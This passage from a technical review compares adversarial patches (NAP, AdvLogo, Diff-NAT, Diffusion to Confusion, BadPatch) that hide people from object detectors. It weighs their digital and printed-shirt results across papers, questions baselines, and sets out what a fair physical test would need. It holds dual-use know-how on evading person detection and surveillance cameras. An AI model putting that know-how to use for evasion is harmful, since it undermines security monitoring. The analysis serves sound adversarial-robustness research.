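The YOLOv5s diffusion patch barely beats NAP, averaging 40.10 to NAP's 40.87 on the seven detectors that neither patch was trained on. The other six diffusion patches average between 43.68 and 48.05 on the detectors they weren't trained on.

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny. Of the eight other detectors, the diffusion patch is stronger on four (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR) and NAP is stronger on the other four (YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4, YOLOv5s and YOLOv7-tiny). NAP has the better average only because of YOLOv4, where it scores 46.80 and the diffusion patch scores 68.89 (lower is better). Without that detector, the diffusion patch would have the better average, at 38.25 compared with 39.64 for NAP.

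YOLOv4 is an odd case in this table. The eight diffusion patches trained on other detectors average 60.57 on it, only slightly below the 63.55 of an unoptimised picture, and the patch trained on YOLOv4 transfers worst of all. AdvLogo's patch for YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv4 to 45.05 in the tests by Miao and colleagues, so this isn't a general weakness of diffusion patches. The table also includes only one NAP patch, and a footnote describes the results for earlier methods as "the best available", so a typical NAP patch might transfer less well.

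### BadPatch and NAP in the same test

In a comparison with fewer complications, Wang and colleagues trained both BadPatch and NAP on YOLOv4-tiny and tested them on the same 11 detectors. BadPatch's attack success rate on YOLOv4-tiny is 79.1% and NAP's is 78.9%, a difference of one person in 500. On the other ten detectors, BadPatch averages about 38.1% and NAP about 36.3%.

The unoptimised source picture for BadPatch already averages about 26% on those ten detectors, so optimisation adds roughly 12 points in transfer. BadPatch leads NAP by less than 2 points. On YOLOv4-tiny, it is 3.4 points below NAP after one pass and needs the second to match it.

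Zheng and colleagues also found a near tie. With no defence, AP was 71.23 with Diffusion to Confusion and 73.48 with NAP. They were comparing defences, so they had little reason to favour either attack. Their result suggests that both attacks are much weaker than the single-digit scores on small YOLO models imply.

### One method, two very different scores

A new attack looks stronger when the older attacks it is compared with perform poorly. Researchers often have to run the older methods themselves, and they may make only a few attempts with default settings on a method that its inventors tuned for months. The AdvLogo and Diff-NAT papers show how much this can matter. Both use the INRIA images. Every score below is for a patch tested on the same detector it was trained against, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

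| Patch | Detector | Score in the AdvLogo paper | Score in the Diff-NAT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | YOLOv4 | 72.53 | 22.63 |
| NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | 57.58 | 23.70 |
| NAP | Faster R-CNN | 44.13 | 42.47 |
| AdvLogo | YOLOv3 | 43.01 | 45.13 |
| AdvLogo | YOLOv4 | 33.08 | 60.92 |
| AdvLogo | YOLOv4-tiny | 22.51 | 78.17 |
| AdvLogo | Faster R-CNN | 38.93 | 46.44 |

AdvLogo does better than NAP in the AdvLogo paper but worse in the Diff-NAT paper on all three detectors where we can compare them. On YOLOv4-tiny, AdvLogo is 35 points ahead in the AdvLogo paper and 54 points behind in the Diff-NAT paper.

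Some of these runs seem to have failed. AdvLogo scored 78.17 on the detector it was trained against, almost the same as the 78.13 that Miao and colleagues measured on YOLOv4-tiny with a generated dog they had not optimised. Patch sizes may differ between the two papers, but a score of 78 on the training detector means the attack had very little effect. NAP's 72.53 on YOLOv4 in the AdvLogo paper is also close to the 75.89 for the same unoptimised dog.

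NAP's results on YOLOv5 in the AdvLogo paper also look suspect. A patch should work best on the detector it was trained on, but the NAP patch trained on YOLOv5 scores 70.10 on that detector, while NAP patches trained on YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4-tiny and Faster R-CNN all do better against it, with scores as low as 50.80. In the tests of PG-ECAP, the method that describes the surroundings in its prompt, NAP scored 5.95 on YOLOv5. Those tests may have used a different size of YOLOv5, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points.

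If we replace the re-run NAP patch for YOLOv4-tiny with the one in Lin and colleagues' table, AdvLogo's 35-point lead on that detector becomes a deficit of almost 14 points (22.51 against 8.67, where lower is better). Most of its lead in transfer also disappears. On the four other detectors that both papers test (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN), AdvLogo averages 44.04, the re-run NAP patch 51.58 and the earlier NAP patch 44.83. Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, so this doesn't show that NAP is better, but AdvLogo's advantage is much less certain than it looks in its own paper.

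Resolution may explain part of the gap in the other direction. Yan and colleagues don't give the resolution of their AdvLogo patches. If they used Diff-NAT's 256 by 256 pixels instead of AdvLogo's original 512 by 512, AdvLogo would have been at a disadvantage, because in their own ablation a latent search was far weaker at the lower resolution. But a lower resolution should have hurt AdvLogo on every detector, and the two papers' results on YOLOv3 differ by at most about 2 points. The largest differences are all on YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny.

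### Did the papers use different copies of YOLOv4-tiny?

Yan and colleagues claim that their method, Diff-NAT, is the strongest attack on YOLOv4-tiny, with an AP of 9.64. They list Diffusion to Confusion at 23.15 and NAP at 23.70, but Lin and colleagues had earlier listed the same two methods at 8.45 and 8.67. With the earlier figures, Diff-NAT would come third.

The other scores for Diffusion to Confusion help to narrow down the cause. Both papers include patches trained on the same five detectors. When these patches are tested on detectors other than YOLOv4-tiny, all 25 pairs of scores agree to within about 1 point. On YOLOv4-tiny, every patch is weaker in the later paper:

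| Diffusion to Confusion patch trained on | YOLOv4-tiny, earlier paper | YOLOv4-tiny, Diff-NAT paper |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 36.05 | 40.95 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 31.74 | 34.51 |
| YOLOv4 | 60.97 | 62.01 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.45 | 23.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.43 | 47.53 |

The simplest explanation is that Yan and colleagues tested the same patches on a different copy of YOLOv4-tiny, with other weights or another implementation. A patch trained on one copy would partly depend on the details of that copy, so it would lose the most when tested on another. This fits the table, where the YOLOv4-tiny patch loses almost 15 points and the others lose between 1 and 5.

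If this is right, the comparison on YOLOv4-tiny is unfair, because Diff-NAT's 9.64 would be a white-box score, while 23.15 would measure transfer to a slightly different detector. A fair test would train all the patches on the same copy of the detector.

Two other explanations fit less well. One is that the scores come from new patches, because Yan and colleagues cite the ICIP 2025 version of Diffusion to Confusion, which describes a different algorithm from the 2023 paper. But patches from a different algorithm are unlikely to have reproduced the other 25 scores so closely. The other is a copying error, which could explain one wrong figure but not five that all moved in the same direction.

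For the NAP patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny, four of the five transfer scores are identical in both papers to two decimal places, and the fifth differs by 0.08. The scores for Diffusion to Confusion vary slightly between the papers, so the exact matches suggest that Yan and colleagues copied NAP's scores from earlier work. But the white-box score in the same row changed from 8.67 to 23.70, and they don't explain why. They may have re-tested the patch only on YOLOv4-tiny, or a fixed test procedure may have reproduced the four matching scores.

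### How much of Diff-NAT's lead remains?

Diff-NAT keeps most of its lead without YOLOv4-tiny. Yan and colleagues report results for NAP, Diffusion to Confusion and Diff-NAT patches trained on each of four detectors. In the table below, the transfer columns give each patch's mean score on the five detectors it wasn't trained on.

| Trained on | NAP, white-box | Diffusion to Confusion, white-box | Diff-NAT, white-box | NAP, transfer | Diffusion to Confusion, transfer | Diff-NAT, transfer |
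|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 8.21 | 5.63 | 42.45 | 46.25 | 36.62 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 14.95 | 13.71 | 55.02 | 58.88 | 48.63 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.70 | 23.15 | 9.64 | 40.19 | 40.09 | 38.18 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 37.71 | 31.99 | 36.90 | 46.39 | 30.33 |

Diffusion to Confusion beats NAP on every training detector, but transfers worse to other detectors in three of the four cases and equally well in the fourth. Its search may overfit the patches to the training detector. The table by Lin and colleagues shows the same pattern of results, although the two papers disagree about YOLOv4-tiny.

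Diff-NAT is the strongest of the three in every row, for both white-box attacks and transfer. Its transfer score averages 38.44 over the four rows, compared with 43.64 for NAP and 47.90 for Diffusion to Confusion (lower is stronger). Weak baselines probably don't explain this lead, since the other two methods' scores outside the YOLOv4-tiny column mostly agree with earlier publications. This is the best published evidence that a diffusion patch can beat NAP at both white-box attacks and transfer, but it comes from the team that invented the method and uses only one patch per detector.

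NAP still beats Diff-NAT on 5 of the 20 individual transfer scores behind the table. Diff-NAT is often weak against YOLOv3. Its patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny leaves YOLOv3's score at 50.95, while NAP's lowers it to 28.81. The choice of training detector matters at least as much as the choice between these methods. Training on Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv4 improves both methods' average transfer scores by 18 points. Comparing two patches trained on different detectors therefore reveals little about their generators.

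### Pixel-optimised patches are still stronger

Patches whose pixels are optimised directly, with no requirement to look natural, still beat both GAN and diffusion patches. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the patch by Thys and colleagues scores 2.68 on YOLOv2, compared with 11.62 for Diffusion to Confusion. It also transfers better, averaging 22.01 on the eight other detectors against 44.87 for the diffusion patch. Diff-NAT comes closer, with 4.37 on YOLOv2, but Yan and colleagues report no scores for the patch by Thys and colleagues, and the directly optimised patches in their comparison, such as LAP, all had to look natural. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, AP with the pixel-optimised patch was less than half the AP with either naturalistic method.

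Miao and colleagues found a smaller difference in transfer. They trained three kinds of patch on each of seven detectors, and averaging over all seven gives:

| Patch | Average mAP on the training detector | Average mAP on the six others |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-optimised | 12.98 | 46.82 |
| AdvLogo | 34.54 | 47.89 |
| NAP | 57.37 | 59.95 |

The pixel-optimised patches are much stronger on the detectors they were trained on, but only about 1 point better on the others. AdvLogo transfers better than they do when trained on three of the detectors and worse when trained on four. The difference is biggest for patches trained on Faster R-CNN, where the pixel-optimised patch averages 28.78 on the other detectors and AdvLogo averages 54.93.

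A natural picture might lose less in transfer because detectors respond differently to fine pixel patterns but all have to handle the same kinds of content. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which attacks that changed a picture's content transferred better than attacks on its pixels. In their table, AdvLogo's average is 13 points worse on the other detectors than on the training detector, and the pixel-optimised patch's is 34 points worse.

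However, the result again depends on the baseline. Their pixel-optimised patch for YOLOv2 averages 38.12 on YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv4-tiny and Faster R-CNN, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The patch by Thys and colleagues, also trained on YOLOv2, averages 19.52 on the same detectors in tests by Lin and colleagues. AdvLogo's patch for YOLOv2 averages 41.10, so it is nearly as strong as the first pixel-optimised patch but much weaker than the second. Thys and colleagues may have picked their published patch from several attempts.

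Researchers have also improved pixel-optimised attacks since 2019. T-SEA, a method from 2023, randomly perturbs the detector during training, so one detector acts somewhat like a group of different ones. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, T-SEA transfers better than BadPatch to YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s, two of the newer detectors they tested. A diffusion method could use the same technique, because perturbing the detector changes how the gradient is computed and doesn't restrict how the patch looks.

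### Do the results hold on other photographs?

A patch might exploit quirks of the INRIA photographs as well as quirks of a detector. To check this, Yan and colleagues tested patches on 2,693 images of people from the large, general COCO dataset, 559 surveillance images, and 200 images of their own.

| Images | Detector | NAP | AdvLogo | Diffusion to Confusion | Diff-NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
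| COCO | YOLOv3 | 35.24 | 42.88 | 35.57 | 32.03 |
| COCO | YOLOv4 | 33.56 | 50.51 | 28.32 | 25.79 |
| Surveillance | YOLOv3 | 27.71 | 31.36 | 14.37 | 13.87 |
| Surveillance | YOLOv4 | 5.87 | 35.59 | 5.00 | 3.45 |
| Their own | YOLOv3 | 34.76 | 45.11 | 27.23 | 18.14 |
| Their own | YOLOv4 | 13.79 | 49.70 | 10.68 | 10.24 |

Diff-NAT has the lowest AP in all six tests, and Diffusion to Confusion beats NAP in five. Diff-NAT leads Diffusion to Confusion by 0.4 to 3.5 points in five tests and by 9 points in the other. Yan and colleagues emphasise the fall from AdvLogo's 35.59 to Diff-NAT's 3.45 on the surveillance images, but NAP had already reached 5.87, and AdvLogo's patch for YOLOv4 did much worse in their tests than in its own paper.

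A low score on new images doesn't necessarily mean a patch generalises well, because some photographs are easier to attack. NAP's AP on YOLOv4 is 22.63 on INRIA, the set it normally trains on, and 5.87 on the surveillance images. Without results for a grey patch or an unoptimised picture on these three sets, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from covering people who were already hard to detect.

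Lin and colleagues found the same effect with MPII, a collection of photographs of people doing different activities. They used YOLOv4-tiny throughout and trained patches on INRIA, MPII or a mixture of the two.

| Trained on | Tested on | NAP | Diffusion to Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | INRIA | 8.67 | 8.45 |
| INRIA | MPII | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| MPII | INRIA | 22.05 | 15.59 |
| MPII | MPII | 7.92 | 6.10 |

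For both methods, the patch trained on INRIA does better on MPII than the patch trained on MPII. Training on MPII and testing on INRIA gives the worst scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two sets differ in the number, position and viewing angle of the people. INRIA may be a better training set for this attack.

NAP's patch is stronger when trained on INRIA and tested on MPII, while Diffusion to Confusion's is stronger in the reverse case. The diffusion patch is also stronger in all three tests after training on the mixture, by 2.3 to 6.1 points. Diffusion patches beat GAN patches more consistently on new photographs than on new detectors.

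### Newer GANs and newer detectors

All these comparisons use NAP, a method from 2021, as the GAN patch. Generators and ways of steering them have improved since then. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn a real picture into a patch, with losses that keep the result close to the original. They call it a conditional GAN, though none of the three losses they list involves a discriminator. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image made the classifier ResNet-50 give the label they chose in 99.98% of cases.

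That figure can't be compared with any of the scores for hiding people, because Kazoom and colleagues attacked image classifiers and didn't test any detectors. They also placed each patch on the part of the image that most influenced a classifier's decision. At random positions, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 8.73%. A patch on someone's shirt moves with the wearer, so an attacker can't choose the best position for each image. Whether a method like this would beat Diff-NAT on person detectors is unknown.

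The detectors are also mostly old. Diff-NAT appeared in 2026, but the newest detector Yan and colleagues tested it on was YOLOv4, from 2020. Miao and colleagues tested detectors up to YOLOv5, and Lin and colleagues up to YOLOv7-tiny. Wang and colleagues used the most recent selection, which includes YOLOv12s, and there BadPatch shared the lead with a pixel-optimised patch.

None of these comparisons covers YOLOv13 or YOLO26 (later detectors in the same series) or open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO, which search an image for whatever a text prompt describes. Open-vocabulary detectors could be harder to fool. All the patches discussed here are trained to lower the score for one fixed class, "person", but a user could also search for "pedestrian" or "a man in a red coat", and a patch trained against one phrase may not work against another.

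## Do the patches still work when printed and filmed?

Printed diffusion patches can hide people from a detector, but the published physical tests are too small and have too few controls to show whether these patches work better than GAN patches after printing. Most published scores come from digital tests. A printed patch can lose some of its effect because the person wearing it moves and a camera captures the image.

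### What changes between the file and the camera?

Ink on cloth can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so a printer replaces the most saturated colours with duller ones. The camera changes the colours again when it adjusts its exposure and white balance. Most cameras also sharpen the image, remove noise and compress it, which can erase faint detail.

Movement or poor focus blurs the print, averaging neighbouring points. Fine light and dark stripes can merge into an even grey, while a large dark shape stays dark. Distance has a similar effect, because the patch covers fewer pixels. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree view and the program shrinks each frame to a width of 416 pixels for the detector. A patch 30 cm wide then covers about 54 pixels at two metres and 27 at four. If the patch was optimised as an image 512 pixels wide, about 19 neighbouring pixels in each row merge into one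 at four metres.

An angled view squeezes the patch in one direction only. When the wearer turns 60 degrees away from the camera, the patch looks half as wide but just as tall. Folds squeeze some parts of the patch and hide others, and they change whenever the wearer moves.

Natural-looking patches might lose less than pixel-optimised ones when printed and filmed, since ordinary pictures contain many large shapes and few extreme colours. But Zheng and colleagues found that the two kinds of patch have similar frequencies, so natural-looking patches may contain just as much fine detail. The optimisation may also have put the pattern that fools the detector in that detail, even when the picture as a whole looks like a dog.

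### Which of these changes does the training imitate?

Training a patch under random transformations, as Thys and colleagues did, is called expectation over transformation. If $A_\phi$ is a random transformation and $\mathcal{R}$ pastes the transformed patch into the photograph $I$, the optimiser minimises the average loss:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[L_{det}(\mathcal{R}(I, A_\phi(P)))\big]$$

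This prepares the patch only for the changes that $A_\phi$ imitates. Lin and colleagues and He and colleagues, who both tested printed diffusion patches, name different ones:

| Change | Diffusion to Confusion | Wuhan University method |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | yes | yes |
| Noise | yes | not named |
| Rotation, shifts and scaling | not named | yes |
| Something covering part of the patch | not named | yes |
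| Printer colours, blur or folds | not named | not named |

Both methods imitate distance to some extent, because people appear at different sizes in the training photographs and the program scales the patch to match. Turning is harder to imitate. A patch looks narrower when its wearer turns, and rotating it within the image doesn't reproduce this. Changing the brightness of all colours equally doesn't imitate white balance, which changes red and blue separately. The total variation term in Diffusion to Confusion may help against blur, since it discourages fine detail.

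*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), an early study of pixel-optimised patches, modelled fabric folds during training. It used thin-plate splines, which move a few reference points on the flat pattern and bend the rest smoothly to follow. On film, the shirt had an ASR of 57% against YOLOv2, compared with 18% for a shirt made with the older method of Thys and colleagues. This gap may overstate the benefit of modelling folds, because when the researchers re-ran the older method on their own data, its ASR never rose much above 25% even in digital tests, far below what Thys and colleagues had reported.

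Researchers have continued to work on folds and on differences between cameras. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lists attacks that address each problem, including one designed to work with any camera.

### How often did detectors miss the wearers?

Lin and colleagues filmed two people with 40 by 30 cm patches on their shirts, moving back and forth and from side to side about two metres from a 720p webcam. YOLOv4-tiny's mAP, counting only people who wore a patch, was 23.33% and 28.80% in two indoor results and 22.72% and 24.50% in two outdoor ones. The paper's text quotes only the lower figure of each pair.

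He and colleagues photographed people wearing shirts printed with the patch next to people in ordinary clothes, one to four metres from a phone camera. They trained the patch on YOLOv3-tiny and tested it on the same detector.

| Scene | Ordinary clothes, detected | Patch shirt, detected |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100% | 14.29% |
| Bedroom | 100% | 15.38% |
| Living room | 100% | 27.78% |
| Dark place | 75% | 30.00% |
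| Street | 100% | 43.75% |
| Courtyard | 100% | 53.84% |

The paper's text reports that the patch lowered detection to about 15% indoors and 43.75% outdoors. These figures leave out the living room and the courtyard, where the patch did worse.

The percentages also suggest very small samples. The smallest counts that would produce them are 2 detections out of 13 in the bedroom, 1 out of 7 in the corridor and 7 out of 13 in the courtyard. If these are the real counts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 45% for the bedroom and 25% to 81% for the courtyard, so even the large difference between those scenes could be due to chance.

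The two studies also got different results outdoors, where the Wuhan patch worked less well than indoors but the Diffusion to Confusion shirts worked slightly better. The leaf-pattern PG-ECAP shirt worked about equally well in woodland and in a lobby.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor He and colleagues break their results down by distance or angle, so we can't tell how quickly the effect fades as the wearer walks or turns away. Sato and colleagues showed unoptimised stop-sign pictures to a Tesla, and the pictures worked less well when the distance changed.

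### Would an ordinary printed shirt do the same?

The people in ordinary clothes are a control in the Wuhan test, since the same camera filmed them in the same light. In the dark place, the detector missed a quarter of them, so the darkness may explain some of the misses there. But they aren't a control for the effect of wearing a large, harmless picture on a shirt. In the digital tests of BadPatch, YOLOv3-tiny missed 38.1% of people with the unoptimised source picture, so part of the effect on film could come from the picture itself rather than its optimisation.

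Lin and colleagues also filmed people without the patch shirts, but don't report how well the detector found them. They printed patches on canvas and paper too, but give no separate scores for these materials. Those scores could have helped to separate the effect of folds from the effect of printing.

The largest collection of photographs, AdvT-shirt-1K, comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed BadPatch. It contains 1,131 photographs of 20 participants wearing nine shirt designs, with the position of every person and patch labelled. The settings include a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall, and some photographs show groups of more than ten people, which makes the collection much more varied than a test with two people in front of a webcam.

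Wang and colleagues ran YOLOv5s on the photographs at several confidence thresholds and concluded that the shirts evade it. However, they describe no photographs of plain shirts, unoptimised pictures or GAN patches. These controls matter for this detector too, since YOLOv5s missed 35.0% of people with the unoptimised source picture in the digital test. People in group photographs may also block each other from view, which makes them harder to detect whatever they wear.

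Wang and colleagues refined their method several times during the six months it took to collect and label the photographs. If the nine designs come from different stages of this work, their average doesn't describe any single version of BadPatch. The dataset is more useful for the purpose its makers suggest, developing and testing programs that find patches in photographs.

### GAN and diffusion prints side by side

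Lin and colleagues say that their shirts beat NAP both indoors and outdoors. Their table lists scores of 25.00% and 33.21% for NAP, and 21.21% and 27.45% for diffusion patches. The claim holds only if these figures are paired in the order listed, which gives leads of 3.79 and 5.76 points. But the two indoor results for Diffusion to Confusion differ by 5.47 points, so a different patch or setting could change the result by about as much as the reported lead.

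The table labels the NAP scores as results for a previous method, and the paper doesn't say whether anyone filmed a NAP shirt again. If the scores come from the earlier NAP paper, the people, rooms and camera were probably different. Scoring only the people who wore a patch makes the calculation the same but doesn't correct for those differences.

Yan and colleagues printed patches from NAP, Diffusion to Confusion and Diff-NAT at 40 by 40 cm, attached them to volunteers and photographed them in several places. In the published examples, which cover four detectors, the Diff-NAT patches hide people or lower the detector's confidence, while the detector still finds people wearing the other patches. They call this a significant advantage, but they give neither a success rate nor the number of photographs, so these selected examples can't show how often it occurs.

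One of the four detectors is YOLOv4-tiny. The digital scores suggest that Yan and colleagues used a different copy of it from Lin and colleagues. If so, the printed Diffusion to Confusion patch was at a disadvantage before anyone photographed it.

### Why doesn't the drop from digital to filmed scores measure physical transfer?

Several papers test the same method both digitally and on film.

| Patch | Detector | Digital | Filmed or photographed |
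|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-optimised shirt, trained with folds | YOLOv2 | ASR 74% | ASR 57% |
| Pixel-optimised shirt, trained with folds | Faster R-CNN | ASR 61% | ASR 47% |
| Diffusion to Confusion | YOLOv4-tiny | mAP 8.45% | mAP 22.72% to 28.80% |
| Wuhan University method | YOLOv3-tiny | mAP 8.37% | 14.29% to 53.84% of wearers detected |
| PG-ECAP | YOLOv5 | mAP 16.00% | ASR 92.75% and 95.59% |

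The pixel-optimised shirt kept 77% of its digital success rate on both detectors. For Diffusion to Confusion, mAP was 14 to 20 points higher on film than in the digital test. We can't say which lost more effectiveness, because mAP doesn't convert into a success rate. The Wuhan and PG-ECAP papers each use one measure for the digital test and another for the physical one.

The digital and filmed tests of Diffusion to Confusion differ in their images as well as in whether the patch is printed. The digital score comes from the 288 INRIA test images, which show many people in different poses and at different distances. The film shows two people at about two metres. A person that close is usually easy to detect, so the patch could score worse on film even if printing did not weaken it. It could also score better if it covers more of the body on the shirt than it did in the digital images.

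Suppose a patch's ASR falls from 70% in a digital test to 50% on film, and the unoptimised picture's falls from 30% to 10%. Optimisation added 40 points in both tests, so its effect didn't shrink, even though the patch's ASR fell by more than a quarter. None of the diffusion papers in the table reports a filmed score for an unoptimised picture, so we can't calculate how much optimisation added on film.

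Video also makes a test look larger than it is. Ten seconds of film at 30 frames per second gives 300 frames, but all of them show the same person in the same shirt and the same light. The number of people, shirts and places tested is a better guide to how reliable the result is.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Other recent work on physical attacks doesn't settle the question about generators, because some of it has moved from patches to whole garments. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested adversarial clothing against several defences, both digitally and physically, but didn't compare diffusion patches with GAN patches. *AdvTiles* (2026) argues that a patch covers only a small part of the body and proposes camouflage clothing made from repeated tiles. It also criticises AdvOcl, a method that uses a diffusion model to make patterns for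 everyday clothes, for relying mainly on digital tests.

A fair comparison of GAN and diffusion patches would film the same people with the same camera, at the same distances and angles, wearing in turn each patch and the unoptimised picture it started from. Filming them in a plain shirt would show how often the detector misses them without a patch. All the prints should be the same size and material. The patches should also be trained with the same transformations and target the same copy of the detector, or the results may reflect those differences instead of the generators.

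Researchers could also measure physical transfer by pasting the digital patches onto the plain shirts in the same footage. The person, pose and background would then match, so most of the remaining difference between the pasted and printed patch would come from printing, folds and the camera.

Researchers would need about 1,250 independent sightings of each shirt to tell an ASR of 75% from one of 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. AdvT-shirt-1K has about 126 photographs per design. Having every participant wear every shirt would reduce the number of sightings needed, because differences between people would largely cancel out. The test would also need several patches from each generator.
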